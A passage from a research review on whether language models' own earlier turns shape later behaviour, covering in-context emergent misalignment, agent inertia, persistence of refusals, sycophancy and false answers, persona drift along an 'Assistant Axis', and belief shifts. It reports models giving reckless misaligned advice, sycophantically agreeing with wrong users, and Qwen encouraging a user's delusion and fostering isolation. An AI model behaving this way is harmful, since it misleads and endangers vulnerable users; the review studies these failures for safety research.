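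This rules out the simplest kind of copying, in which the model just repeats earlier statements. A further test with the financial advice also counts against a slightly more sophisticated kind. Liu and colleagues kept the question-and-answer layout but labelled the samples as negative examples, and Gemini gave no misaligned answers. When they labelled the samples as reports about other people's cases, 0.8% of its answers were misaligned. Gemini's answers evidently depended on whether the advice was presented as an example to follow.

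In the test most relevant to long chats, the researchers put the advice in real assistant turns, so that it looked like the model's own earlier replies. The test used 35 new questions and added Grok 4.1 to the models tested. For comparison, the researchers put the same advice in a software tool's output. They ran each version with and without an instruction to continue the style and attitude of the earlier responses. The table shows the percentage of misaligned answers.

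| Where the advice appeared | Gemini, finance | Gemini, sports | Grok, finance | Grok, sports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant's turns | 4.8 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Assistant's turns, with instruction to continue | 52.4 | 45.7 | 35.2 | 19.0 |
| Tool output | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Tool output, with instruction to continue | 44.8 | 45.7 | 1.0 | 1.9 |

Eight reckless replies in the assistant's own turns had almost no effect on its answers to unrelated questions unless the user asked for more replies like them. The high rates of reckless answers after such a request are weak evidence of self-conditioning, because a model that follows instructions would produce them anyway.

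The first row is a problem for a simple persona account. Unprompted reckless advice from the assistant should be better evidence of the assistant's character than samples inside a user's message, yet the samples had a much larger effect. On the same 35 questions, Gemini gave misaligned answers 53% to 68% of the time after sample prompts and responses in four layouts.

One possible explanation is that an ordinary chat keeps the model close to its post-training persona, while a block of samples with an empty space at the end looks more like raw text to complete. The prior against a reckless character would then be much stronger in a real chat, and eight bad turns might be too few to overcome it. Another is that the block acts as an implicit instruction to answer in the same way. Liu and colleagues can't distinguish between these explanations, and they note that ordinary instruction-following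 predicts much of what they found.

More examples didn't increase misalignment either, although the equation from Bigelow and colleagues predicts that they should. With two to eight samples of financial advice, about 40% of Gemini's coherent answers were misaligned. This fell to 9% with 32 samples and 8% with 64. Gemini also refused more often as the context got longer. Because this test used only one set of samples, the decline may reflect the particular examples added rather than their number. But it could also occur because too much bad advice makes the model treat the context as suspect, which would fit the reversed result in Mistral too.

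The effect varied greatly between models. In a smaller test with sample prompts and responses, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Qwen3.5 gave no misaligned answers. They produced only 32 answers in each version, so the test could have missed a misalignment rate of a few percent. Several older open models also showed no consistent effect, even with up to 128 samples.

The 64 and 35 questions covered other subjects, so this work doesn't show whether reckless financial advice in the assistant's turns leads to more of the same. Copying could still be strong within that subject. The study gives evidence only against a broad change of character in an ordinary chat, for the models and numbers of turns tested.

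Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, compared the effects of training with those of examples in the context. They trained four models on insecure code and found that the models' answers were less harmful the further a question was from the training data, measured by the difference in activations (average correlation −0.75). They argue that this is evidence against a general evil persona, which should misbehave on all kinds of questions.

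With eight examples of evil answers in the context and no such training, the average correlation was +0.43. This is weak evidence that examples in the context produce the general persona that training does not, because the researchers seem to have measured distance from the insecure code in both cases. The eight examples were not about code, so there was no reason to expect their influence to fade with distance from it. The result still shows that examples and training spread misbehaviour differently, so evidence about one may not apply to the other.

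### Inertia in long tasks

The strongest evidence for copying comes from agents, which often act dozens of times in one conversation. In *Mitigating Conversational Inertia in Multi-Turn Agents*, Wan, Cao and colleagues (2026) studied attention, the mechanism that determines how much each earlier token influences the next one. When an agent wrote a new response, it attended especially strongly to the same position in its earlier responses. For example, while writing the tenth token, it attended to tokens around the tenth position in those responses.

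The researchers call the tendency to imitate earlier responses conversational inertia. It resembles what induction heads do. These are parts of a model that match the current text to an earlier occurrence and predict whatever followed it. If "go north" appeared earlier in the transcript, an induction head makes "north" more likely after the next "go".

This pattern fits copying better than inference about character. Both hypotheses require a model to use its earlier turns, so attention to those turns in general would not show which is right. But inferring whether the author of the answers is careless would not obviously require comparing them position by position.

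Attention to earlier assistant responses also grew steadily as the conversation got longer, while attention to the user's messages stayed about the same and attention to the original instructions fell. Length alone would not explain why attention to the assistant's responses grew so much more than attention to the user's messages.

Wan and colleagues also had models choose an action twice in the same situation, once with the full history in context and once with only the recent part. They report that actions chosen with the full history showed stronger inertia. On eight tasks, including mazes, online shopping and household chores, Qwen3-8B with thinking off averaged 54.4 with its full history and 64.9 with only the last six rounds. The gap was widest in the maze, where the scores were 39 and 74.

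Clearing the history at intervals worked better still. The software let the agent's transcript grow to twelve rounds, then deleted all but the latest round. This raised Qwen's average to 68.9, and GPT-4o-mini scored 71.1, compared with 64.6 with its full history. On household chores and shopping, however, GPT-4o-mini did better with the full history than with either shorter history, presumably because those tasks required the older information.

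These comparisons can't isolate the effect of the model's own words, because deleting an old round removes the agent's action along with the environment's response and also shortens the dialogue. Wan and colleagues therefore write that the attention pattern is "associated with" imitation, without claiming that it causes imitation. The pattern can also appear when a model isn't repeating itself, as in one maze where it was strong even though the agent's responses were diverse. Agents often use a fixed layout for their answers, and a model may attend to the matching position in an earlier answer just to identify what kind of information belongs there.

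A training experiment gives somewhat better evidence. The researchers trained models to prefer the action chosen with a short history over the one chosen with a long history, without using information about which action was more successful. Attention to matching positions in earlier responses fell by more than 10%, a larger drop than in attention to earlier responses in general. With periodic clearing, Qwen's average rose from 68.9 to 72.5, but Llama-3.1-8B's rose only from 59.2 to 59.8.

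The training may have improved the models in other ways too, so the attention pattern isn't necessarily what held them back. Still, it matters that training the models to prefer actions chosen with less history weakened this pattern in particular.

### Can both be true?

The two hypotheses explain different parts of the evidence. Copying explains why agents keep repeating an action and why wrong answers return unchanged. Inference explains why harmless facts led the model to express Hitler's opinions, and it may explain why nonsense answers shifted safety advice. Neither hypothesis in its simplest form explains why eight reckless assistant turns produced almost no broad misalignment. That result is compatible with either copying limited to similar questions or inference from a very strong prior.

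A model could both infer a character and copy a pattern, because the two may use different parts of the network. Induction heads could reproduce the form of earlier answers while other parts represent who seems to be speaking. Copying can also be a narrow form of inference. Berczi and colleagues describe the model as weighing broad concepts, such as a historical figure, against narrow exceptions, such as answering one question differently. A broad concept has the advantage when it explains many different pieces of evidence.

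Inferring a character could produce the same behaviour as copying a pattern. In an invented example, a model's wrong sums could come from either of two off-persona speakers: a narrow one, who is a good assistant but bad at sums, or a broad one, who is careless and dishonest about everything. Before the chat, the narrow speaker is 20 times as probable as the broad one. The narrow speaker gets 60% of sums wrong and the broad one gets 30% wrong, so each wrong sum doubles the odds in favour of the narrow speaker. After three wrong sums, the odds are 160 to 1. The model should then predict more wrong sums but almost no dishonesty, as it would if it were copying its earlier mistakes.

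Suppose the assistant now invents a discount, which the narrow speaker would do 1% of the time and the broad speaker 30% of the time. The odds drop to about 5 to 1 in favour of the narrow speaker. If an unprovoked accusation follows, with the same probabilities, the broad speaker becomes more than five times as probable as the narrow one. Two lapses of different kinds have then outweighed both the three wrong sums and the narrow speaker's original advantage.

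If models work like this, the usual experiments would miss most of the broad effect because they repeatedly plant the same kind of lapse. The nonsense answers and biographical facts would have spread further because they pointed to a whole persona rather than a single habit. This explanation depends on models linking the different lapses, which they may not do if they represent dishonesty, flattery and carelessness separately.

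Researchers could test this with two edited histories of the same length, each containing six lapses. In one, the assistant makes six arithmetic mistakes. In the other, it makes two arithmetic mistakes, invents two facts and is rude twice. A third history with no lapses would be the control. Researchers would then test some other behaviour after each history, such as whether the model admits that it doesn't know an answer. If the model is simply copying, neither set of lapses should change that behaviour, but if it is inferring a character, the mixed set should change it more than the arithmetic mistakes do.

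## Do refusals, flattery and false answers persist from one turn to the next?

Most of the experiments so far planted behaviour in a model's history. In *Old Habits Die Hard*, Simhi, Barez and colleagues (2026) instead let the model write its own history and counted how often it gave false answers, refused or was sycophantic (told users what they seemed to want to hear) twice in a row.

They tested Llama-3.1-8B, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-8B (with thinking on) on six sets of questions. They ran 100 conversations for each model on each question set, each with 20 alternating user and model turns. Each conversation began with one sample exchange, such as a harmful request and the reply "I refuse to answer that question". After that, every answer in the history was the model's own.

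Natural Questions and TriviaQA contain general-knowledge questions with short answers, and any answer that didn't match the official one counted as a hallucination. SORRY-Bench and Do-Not-Answer contain requests that a model might refuse.

In the two sycophancy sets, the user suggests an answer and asks whether the model agrees. In one, the user confidently gives a wrong answer, and the model counts as sycophantic if it agrees. In the other, the user gives the right answer but claims to be usually wrong, and the model counts as sycophantic if it doesn't clearly confirm the answer. That second measure has little to do with flattery, and a model that was sincerely mistaken about the fact would also count.

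The researchers labelled refusals and sycophancy automatically by looking for phrases such as "I'm sorry" or "you are correct". They checked 900 labels across the three behaviours by hand and found about 6.5% wrong.

### A chain with two states

Simhi and colleagues treated each conversation as a Markov chain, a process that moves between states with probabilities that depend only on its current state. Their chain has two states: the latest answer either shows the behaviour (+) or doesn't (−). These are the averages for SORRY-Bench across the three models:

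| Latest answer | Next answer is a refusal | Next answer is not a refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal (+) | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Not a refusal (−) | 0.33 | 0.67 |

The trace of this table is the sum of the two probabilities of staying in the same state:

trace = P(+ | +) + P(− | −) = 0.90 + 0.67 = 1.57

If the next answer did not depend on the latest one, the two rows would be identical. A model that refused 60% of requests whatever it had just done would have a trace of 0.6 + 0.4 = 1, and any other refusal rate would also give 1. The trace is above 1 when the behaviour tends to persist and below 1 when the model tends to switch.

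Since P(− | −) = 1 − P(+ | −), we can also write

trace − 1 = P(+ | +) − P(+ | −)

The amount above 1 is how much more common the behaviour is after a turn that showed it than after one that didn't. For SORRY-Bench, this is 90% minus 33%, or 57 percentage points.

The same number is the second eigenvalue of the table. A matrix's eigenvalues add up to its trace, and one of them is 1 here because each row adds up to 1, so the other is trace − 1. This second eigenvalue determines how quickly the effect of the starting state fades. After another turn, an eigenvalue of 0.57 shrinks the gap from 57 points to 32 (0.57² ≈ 0.32), and an eigenvalue of 0.12 shrinks it from 12 points to about 1.

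### How much the behaviours persisted

| Question set | Behaviour | Rate after a turn with it | Rate after a turn without it | Trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | False answer | 44% | 32% | 1.12 |
| Natural Questions | False answer | 74% | 62% | 1.13 |
| User confidently wrong | Sycophancy | 25% | 11% | 1.14 |
| User right but unsure | Sycophancy | 55% | 23% | 1.33 |
| SORRY-Bench | Refusal | 90% | 33% | 1.57 |
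| Do-Not-Answer | Refusal | 89% | 30% | 1.59 |

All six traces are above 1. Refusals persisted the most and false answers the least.

On Natural Questions, the models gave false answers 74% of the time after a false answer and 62% of the time after a correct one. Only the 12-point gap could be carry-over, and most of the 74% reflects how hard the questions were. Simhi and colleagues also see strong carry-over in some of the individual rates, such as this 74%, which is misleading.

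The researchers then tested GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 on the four sets without refusals, because the providers' filters might have interfered with the refusal sets. Traces ranged from 1.02 to 1.23 for GPT-5 and from 0.99 to 1.40 for Opus 4.5. Both models had their highest trace when the user was right but unsure. When the user was confidently wrong, the traces were 1.05 for GPT-5 and 0.99 for Opus 4.5, so the more familiar kind of sycophancy hardly persisted.

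### Similar questions

A high trace doesn't show that one answer influenced the next, because the researchers put similar questions next to each other. They started with a random question, used another model to find the most similar remaining one, and repeated this until they had sorted the whole set. Each conversation consisted of consecutive questions from this sequence. This kept the conversations on topic, but a request for a weapon recipe would probably follow another such request, and a model with no memory of its previous answer would refuse both.

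As with the agent whose mistakes clustered in hard files, this could produce a high trace even if no answer affected the next. If a model refused 95% of requests on half the topics and 20% on the other half, and neighbouring requests always came from the same half, it would refuse 82% of requests that follow a refusal and only 24% of those that follow an answer. That gives a trace of 1.58, about as high as the real traces for refusal. These numbers are invented, but a large difference between topics is plausible. Qwen3-8B, for example, answered a Do-Not-Answer question about how Bloomberg protects its data.

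Simhi and colleagues also found that the latest turn had by far the largest effect, but turns two and three steps back still helped predict the next answer. Similarity between the questions could explain this too, because three refusals in a row are better evidence of a harmful topic than one.

When the researchers shuffled the questions so that neighbours were no longer similar, the traces fell to between 1.00 and 1.12. This drop is consistent with similar questions having produced most of the effect, but also with real carry-over that is limited to related topics. For example, refusing to explain one poison may make a model more likely to refuse a question about another poison, but have less effect on how it answers a question about tax.

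The small effect that remained after shuffling is in one way better evidence of carry-over than the much larger effect found before shuffling, because similarity between neighbouring turns can't explain it. It could still have another cause. For instance, if a model refuses more often as a conversation gets longer, refusals will cluster in the later turns even if none of them influences the next.

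The same problem affects studies with more natural conversations. In *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026), a second model played a user who asked two follow-up questions about law, research, medicine or programming. The share of unsupported claims rose from turn to turn in law, research and medicine, where the models had to cite sources. Between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references in the first answer reappeared later, and Fan and colleagues argue that the models were conditioning on their own mistakes.

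The repeated references are good evidence that particular mistakes persist. But at least 80% of the incorrect references did not recur, so repetition probably explains only part of the rise. The follow-up questions may also have been harder, since they often ask for more detail. In programming, the trend went the other way, which Fan and colleagues attribute to the questions narrowing from building a whole program to fixing one function.

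### The same question after a different answer

A better test compares a model's answers to the same question after different histories, as Simhi and colleagues did with Llama-3.1-8B. They cut each set to 200 questions so that the same question would come up in many conversations. They kept only the questions that had come up both after a turn with the behaviour and after a turn without it.

The published table of results appears to have its two rows swapped. It implies that Llama repeated a refusal only 17% of the time on Do-Not-Answer but followed one answer with another 88% of the time. In the main results for the three models, those rates are 89% and 70%. In all six columns, the rate that is higher in one table is lower in the other, and exchanging the row labels removes the conflict every time. The latest version of the paper still has these labels. The sum of the two rates is the same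 either way:

| Question set | Trace in the main test (three models) | Sum of the two rates with the question fixed (Llama only) |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 1.13 | 1.03 |
| TriviaQA | 1.12 | 1.03 |
| User confidently wrong | 1.14 | 1.13 |
| User right but unsure | 1.33 | 1.20 |
| SORRY-Bench | 1.57 | 1.17 |
| Do-Not-Answer | 1.59 | 1.05 |

With the labels exchanged, Llama refused Do-Not-Answer requests 88% of the time after a refusal and 83% after an answer, a gap of 5 points compared with 59 in the main test. Refusal also no longer stands out as the most persistent behaviour, because the highest sum is now for users who were right but unsure.

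Similar questions don't necessarily explain the other 54 points, because the main test averages three models and the fixed-question test uses only one. A set of 200 questions also has fewer closely related questions than a set of several thousand, so the conversations were probably less coherent, and real carry-over might have been weaker too.

The selection of questions could push the result in the opposite direction. A question that every model always refuses will usually sit next to others like it, so it would rarely follow one that the model answered. The remaining questions are probably more borderline than average, and a model may be easier to sway on those. The paper also gives no margins of error for these figures, so the sums of 1.03 may be due to chance.

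Still, this is the study's strongest evidence that history affects the next answer. The models always chose their most likely next token, so when Llama answered the same question differently, the cause must have been something earlier in the transcript rather than random word choice. In a related check on the sorted conversations, Llama showed the behaviour in some conversations but not in others for between 9% and 33% of repeated questions, depending on the set.

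The previous answer may not have been the cause. The researchers seem to have sorted each set only once, so a given question would nearly always have followed the same question. The previous answer could then differ only because the conversation had started at a different point in the sequence. An earlier start means a longer transcript with more questions from the user, and either could have changed both answers separately. The researchers could have ruled this out by replacing only the previous answer and keeping everything before it the same, but they did not.

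### The angle between two behaviours

Simhi and colleagues also looked inside the three open models for a sign of this persistence. They recorded each model's activations at the first token of every answer, in a layer 85% of the way through the network. They averaged the activations for answers with the behaviour and did the same for answers without it. We can picture each average as an arrow in a space with thousands of dimensions. If the two arrows are **h**₊ and **h**₋, the angle θ between them is given by

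cos θ = (**h**₊ · **h**₋) / (|**h**₊| |**h**₋|)

A small angle means the model's average internal state is similar whether or not it shows the behaviour. Simhi and colleagues report average angles of about 11° for false answers, 22° to 25° for sycophancy and 42° to 52° for refusal.

Behaviours with larger angles also tended to have higher traces. Across the 18 pairings of a model with a question set, the rank correlation between angle and trace was 0.78, where 1 means the two rankings match exactly. The researchers call this a geometric trap, meaning that the further apart the two states are, the harder it is for the model to move between them. In the lay summary of *Old Habits Die Hard*, they write that earlier responses "confine the LLM's internal state to a specific region".

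The shuffled conversations count against this explanation. Shuffling left the angles about as large as before but removed most of the persistence, so a large angle can't be enough to trap a model. The researchers acknowledge that the correlation does not show causation.

The correlation may also be weaker evidence than 18 data points would usually provide, because the points cluster by type of behaviour. Refusal is high on both measures and false answers are low on both, so much of the correlation comes from differences among three behaviours. Those differences could arise simply because refusals often begin with the same few words, such as "I'm sorry", whereas a wrong answer to a trivia question can begin with any name, just like a right one. The activations at the first token would then differ much more between refusing and answering than between right and wrong answers, even in a model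 with no carry-over.

The researchers also measured how far the activations turned between one answer and the next. The activations hardly turned when the behaviour stayed the same. When it changed, they turned by about 77% of the full angle on average, and the researchers interpret the shortfall as a trace of the previous state. If so, the shortfall should have been largest for the most persistent behaviour, but it was not. The activations turned by 94% of the full angle on SORRY-Bench and only about half of it on TriviaQA. Simhi and colleagues describe these results as mixed.

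Borderline questions could explain the incomplete turns. When a model refuses one request and answers a very similar one, both requests are probably borderline. Its activations would then be closer than usual to the midpoint between refusing and answering, regardless of what it had said earlier.

### When persistence is good

The assistant persona should refuse harmful requests. If the high traces for refusal partly reflect real carry-over, then carry-over can also keep a model in its assistant role. For example, a model that has turned down three dangerous requests may be more likely to turn down a fourth. Correct answers also persist. On TriviaQA, the models were right 68% of the time after a right answer and 56% of the time after a wrong one.

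The 57-point gap on SORRY-Bench could mean that refusing makes a model more cautious, that answering a doubtful request makes it more permissive, or both. To find out, we need to know how the model responds to the same request with no history.

*Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (Jordan, 2026) provides this comparison for nine models, most of them newer than those Simhi and colleagues tested. The 60 test questions asked for negative opinions, such as which airline has the worst safety culture. Each model answered them either with no history or after an extreme request on an unrelated topic, which it usually refused.

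After the unrelated request, five models complied with the test question 12 to 31 percentage points less often, and two showed no clear change. Claude Opus 5 and Opus 4.5 complied more often, by 17 and 11 points. So a refusal does not reliably lead to more refusals, at least when the subject changes.

Refusing may explain little of the drop in compliance, even in the five models. All nine models also complied less often after answering a harmless factual question on the same topic as the test question. Claude Haiku 4.5 complied about 30% of the time with no history, but only 0.3% of the time after either refusing the extreme request or answering the harmless question. Five of the nine models, including GPT-5 mini and four Claude models, complied more often after the extreme request than after the harmless question. The two first turns differed in topic as well as in whether the model answered,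 so Jordan suggests adding a harmless question on an unrelated topic to separate the effect of refusing from the effect of changing the subject.

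## In ordinary conversation, is it the model's words or the user's that cause the drift?

In long chats, a chatbot can gradually become a user's devoted companion or start to endorse the user's delusions. These changes cause more worry than refusals or false answers, and are harder to measure. To find out why they happen, researchers first need to measure how far a model has moved from its assistant persona at each turn. Lu and colleagues derived such a measure from the activations of three open models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B.

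### Measuring distance from the assistant

The researchers prepared five instructions for each of 275 roles and a shared list of 240 questions, such as how the character views people who take credit for others' work. Each model answered every question under every instruction, which gave 1,200 answers per role. An AI grader picked out the answers in which the model had taken on the role, and the researchers averaged the model's activations over those answers. They also averaged its activations over answers it gave as its ordinary self.

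The Assistant Axis is the difference between these averages:

**v** = (average for the default assistant) − (average over all fully played roles)

If **h** is the average activation over a new answer and **v** is the vector of length 1 along the axis, the answer's position on the axis is **h** · **v**. A high value means the model's internal state resembles its normal assistant state, and a low value means it resembles role-play. The axis is also close to the direction along which the roles differ most, with consultants and reviewers towards one end and ghosts and bards towards the other.

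Moving a model along the axis changes what it does. When Lu and colleagues told Qwen to act as a debugger and asked its name, it said it was Qwen. When they also pushed its activations away from the assistant, it said it was Alex Carter, a software developer with over ten years of experience. Pushing the models toward the assistant made them much less likely to comply with prompts that tell a model to play a harmful character, which worked 65% to 89% of the time without any push.

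### Which conversations drift

Lu and colleagues then had Kimi K2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 play users who talked to the three models. Each pair held 100 conversations of up to 15 turns in each of four areas: coding, writing, therapy-like talk, and philosophical discussion about AI. The models stayed in the assistant's normal range when they helped with code and writing. In the therapy-like and philosophical conversations they moved well away from it, whichever model played the user.

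Lu and colleagues next tried to predict a model's position from the user's latest message alone. They converted about 15,000 messages per model into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and fitted a regression. The regression accounted for 53% to 77% of the variation in the position of the next answer (R² of 0.53 to 0.77), but only 10% of the variation in the change from the previous answer (R² of 0.10). They concluded that the model's position depends mostly on the latest user message and not on its previous position.

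This is the most serious challenge to self-conditioning in ordinary conversation, because a model's own earlier lapses should matter little if each answer mainly reflects the message just before it. But the two R² values are weaker evidence than they seem, since opposite explanations would produce the same pattern.

Suppose first that the model has no inertia at all. Its position xₜ at turn *t* depends only on the user's message uₜ and on chance:

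xₜ = f(uₜ) + chance

The change from the previous turn then depends on two messages, uₜ and uₜ₋₁, but the regression uses only uₜ. If the messages in a chat were unrelated, R² for the change would be half of R² for the position, or about 0.27 to 0.39. The observed value of 0.10 may be lower because a user's successive messages are similar.

Now suppose that the model has nothing but inertia, so each answer starts from the position of the last one:

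xₜ = xₜ₋₁ + chance

Suppose also that users adapt to what they have just read, and write more intimately to a chatbot that has become more intimate. The latest message would then predict the next position well, because it reflects the previous answer, but it would not predict the change, which is pure chance. R² would again be high for position and low for change, even though the user's words had no effect.

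Real conversations are probably somewhere in between. Some of the high R² must also come from differences between the four areas, since a message about software usually belongs to a chat in which the model never drifted. A regression on both the user's message and the model's previous position would be more informative, though it still wouldn't prove a cause.

Lu and colleagues acknowledge that the user's message depends on the conversation so far. In one of their examples of messages that preceded low positions, the user complained that the model was "still hedging, still performing" a routine about its training. The user could only write this because of the model's earlier answers.

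A chatbot can therefore affect its own later answers through the user. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) simulates this with a user who starts undecided about a claim and updates rationally over 100 rounds. The user spiralled into a delusion more often when the chatbot was more sycophantic, because the chatbot's replies changed the user's beliefs, which changed what the user wrote next. Anyone who looked only at the last message in such a chat would blame the user for an opinion that the chatbot had helped to create.

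Drift doesn't need a human user either. According to *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026), LLaMA-2-70B drifted significantly within eight rounds of chatting with itself. Lu and colleagues describe the explanation proposed for this result, that models attend less to their original instructions as a dialogue goes on. That would be a separate cause from anything either side says, although it applies mainly to personas assigned by a prompt.

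### Replaying the same user messages

No run in the Assistant Axis study replaced the model's earlier turns and left everything else alone. The nearest thing to it is a set of case studies in which the researchers replayed a conversation with identical user messages while holding the model's activations near the assistant. Their method, activation capping, does nothing as long as the position **h** · **v** is above a threshold τ. If the position falls below τ, it adds just enough of **v** to bring it back:

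**h** ← **h** + (τ − **h** · **v**) **v**

When τ was set at about the average position of normal assistant answers, capping reduced harmful answers to the role-playing prompts by nearly 60% without lowering overall performance on four tests of ability.

In one case study, a user came to believe that they were developing a new theory of AI consciousness, and mentioned that their family was worried. Qwen told the user they were "touching the edges of something real". In another, Qwen promised an increasingly isolated user that it would be with them forever. When the researchers replayed the same user messages with capping, Qwen stopped encouraging the delusion in the first chat and suggested contact with other people in the second.

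The user's messages therefore did not make the harmful answers inevitable. But capping affected every answer, so the final one had both a cleaner history and a direct push towards the assistant persona, and either could explain the improvement. Researchers could separate the two effects by capping the early answers and switching the cap off before the last one. If the last answer were still sound, the improvement would be due to the cleaner history.

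### A role first, then a harmful question

Lu and colleagues also tested whether a model that has just played a role is more willing to do harm. They combined their 275 roles with 10 harmless questions to produce 2,750 first turns. They followed each of these with 440 harmful questions, one at a time, such as how to carry out a ransomware attack.

The further a model's first answer was from the assistant end of the axis, the more often it gave a harmful answer next. The correlation was between 0.39 and 0.52, so distance accounted for roughly 15% to 27% of the variation. Models whose first answer was close to the assistant end very rarely gave harmful answers. The kind of role also mattered, since a demon was more harmful than an angel even though both are about equally far from the assistant.

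This may not show that an off-persona turn leads to a worse one, because the instruction to play the role was presumably still in the context when the harmful question arrived. A model told to play a demon may give demonic advice on the second turn because of that instruction, whatever it said on the first. Even on the persona account, the performance itself would have only a small effect, since requested role-play is weak evidence about the speaker's character.

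The study's data might allow a better comparison. Each role came with 10 different first questions, so one could hold the instruction nearly constant by looking only at the demon role, and check whether answers further from the assistant preceded more harm. An even better test would delete the instruction before the second turn in half of the runs, and replace the in-character answer with an ordinary one in half of each group.

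### Real coding sessions

The coding chats in the Assistant Axis study were short, and their users were simulated. *ContextEcho* (Ding, Yu and colleagues, 2026) used 57 long, donated work sessions with AI agents, most of them on software. For its main comparison, it stopped one session of 1,242 user turns at 12 points and asked 23 models to put the task aside and answer a short question, such as which programming language they liked best. As a control, the models answered the same questions after meaningless filler text of the same length.

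After the filler, a model would typically say it had no preferences, but after the real session it might pick Python. A grader scored each answer from 0 to 3 for how closely it matched an assistant's usual manner, and 17 of the 23 models scored at least 0.3 lower after the real session.

A stated fondness for Python is a very mild kind of drift, and some people wouldn't count it as a fault. These results may differ from those of Lu and colleagues because they measured activations while a model answered questions about code, whereas Ding and colleagues interrupted the work to ask the model about itself.

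The filler control makes length an unlikely explanation, but it doesn't show whose words were responsible, because the filler replaced the user's messages, the output of software tools and the agent's turns together. The agent in the session was a Claude model, so most of the 23 models were not reading their own words. Ding and colleagues say that drift caused by a model's own transcript has not been tested in any of them.

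Two further findings are evidence against a slow build-up of the model's own lapses as the cause of the shift. The shift was already present at the earliest point measured and did not grow steadily after that. Shuffled sessions and unrelated ones produced a similar shift, so the exact sequence of turns seems to matter less than the presence of real work in the context.

The size of the effect is uncertain. Across all 57 sessions, the main grader found an average drop of 0.165 points for Claude Sonnet 5, but five grader models from different companies disagreed about whether scores had gone down or up. The effect also varies between models. In tests from September 2026, Claude Opus 5's score dropped by 1.20 points, while GPT-6's hardly changed.

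### Removing the model's turns

If a model's own words are harmful, removing them from the history should help. Huang and colleagues tested this on 350 real chats of 5 to 10 rounds. They had four models answer the user's messages with the full history and with several reduced versions. GPT-5 then judged which answer was better and which stayed closer to the topic. The table shows how many of the four models did about as well with each reduced version as with the full history.

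| What the model saw | Similar quality | Equally on topic |
|---|---|---|
| User's turns and one-sentence summaries of its answers | 3 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Last exchange only | 3 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| User's turns only | 1 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Latest message only | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 |

Omitting all the assistant's turns lowered quality only modestly, partly because 36.4% of the later messages were new requests that needed no history. Many of the others gave enough detail for the model to start again from the user's words alone. The loss was concentrated in genuine follow-ups, as one would expect when a user asks for changes to a draft the model can no longer see.

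The version without assistant turns also added an instruction to focus only on the user's latest message, which might have helped the models stay on topic on its own.

When Huang and colleagues replaced the logged answers with each model's own earlier answers, GPT-OSS-20B and a small DeepSeek model did better with those answers removed from the history. GPT-5.2 and Qwen3-4B still did better with the full history. Answer quality is a simpler explanation for the first two results than a special susceptibility to a model's own words. The logs contained answers from GPT-4 and other leading models, which were probably more useful than what these smaller models wrote, so a small model lost less when its own answers were removed.

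Removing the models' earlier replies helped more clearly in mathematics. Huang and colleagues gave the models 103 school problems in pieces and found that accuracy partly recovered without those replies. In some failed conversations, a detail the model had invented early on persisted until the final answer. In another, the model carried faulty reasoning through several rounds and then declared the problem impossible.

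*Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human–AI Conversations* (2026) followed up this work with newer models and reported much larger gains. On problems that users revealed in pieces, removing the assistant's turns raised GPT-5-mini's accuracy from 60% to 85% in mathematics and from 16% to 74% in programming. These gains are larger than usual because the researchers chose problems that the model mostly failed with its full history. On a complete set of 107 database problems, GPT-5.4-mini improved from 56% to 69%.

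The same edit failed when an agent had to look things up. In a test of handling customers' telephone faults, three models solved 68% to 79% of cases with their full history and none without their own turns. Only those turns recorded the results of their checks, so the models repeated the checks until they ran out of steps.

In a more precise experiment in the follow-up, the researchers removed one passage at a time. They took 111 passages that an assistant had naturally written in 30 conversations, and generated the final answer many times with and without each passage, keeping everything else identical. Removing a passage raised accuracy by only 2 percentage points on average, but the effects varied more than chance would predict. In 16 cases, removing the passage changed accuracy by at least 25 points, up or down, while chance alone would have produced about 9 such cases.

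Most of what these models wrote did no measurable harm, but a few passages did a lot. This would be easy to miss in a study that blanks the whole history. Using planted mistakes also calls for caution, because a deliberately chosen error can be far more damaging than a typical passage from a real conversation. Removing a false statement that the researchers had inserted raised accuracy by about 37 points.

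The harm may not depend on the model treating the assistant's earlier turns as its own. The researchers had a separate copy of GPT-5-mini review the conversation, work out what the user wanted, and pass its analysis to the model that would answer. That model scored 60% on mathematics without a reviewer, 80% when the reviewer saw only the user's messages, and 40% when the reviewer also saw the assistant's turns. These are single runs on about 20 problems. Still, the reviewer was not playing the assistant, so its mistakes look more like ordinary reliance on bad information than a change of character.

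None of these removal experiments measured persona drift. They scored answers for correctness, quality or relevance. Most of the answers were to requests for practical help, where Lu and colleagues found little drift.

### Changes in stated opinions

A model's opinions are closer to its character than its answers to sums are. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked models for their views, gave them something to discuss or read, and asked again. In the debates, two models argued opposite sides of a moral dilemma or a safety question. In the persuasion test, one model spent ten rounds trying to change the other's mind. In the reading and research tests, the questions were about politics, and the material came from conservative or progressive authors. The table shows the percentage of stated views that changed.

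| Model | Debate | Persuasion | Reading | Research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7 | 72.7 | 13.5 | 1.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 24.9 | 27.2 | 18.4 | 10.6 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 44.4 | 37.8 | 12.2 | 10.1 |
| Grok 4 | not tested | not tested | 27.2 | 10.8 |

The reading results show that a model's answers can shift with hardly any of its own words in the context. Grok 4 was given conservative philosophy only in its context, and its weights stayed the same, although AIhub's *The malleable mind* (2026), a summary by the paper's first author, describes it as having been "trained" on the text. The shifts generally followed the politics of the text, so they were not just random variation between answers.

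The debates and the reading covered different topics, and a model that argues back is a much more direct influence than a book, so the results don't establish that conversation moves models more than reading does, or that the models' own turns account for the difference. The debates are also hard to explain by simple carry-over. After several rounds of defending a position, a model has written a lot in favour of it, yet GPT-5 changed more than half of its answers. Its opponent's arguments, or its own concessions to them, apparently had more influence, but Geng and colleagues did not separate the two.

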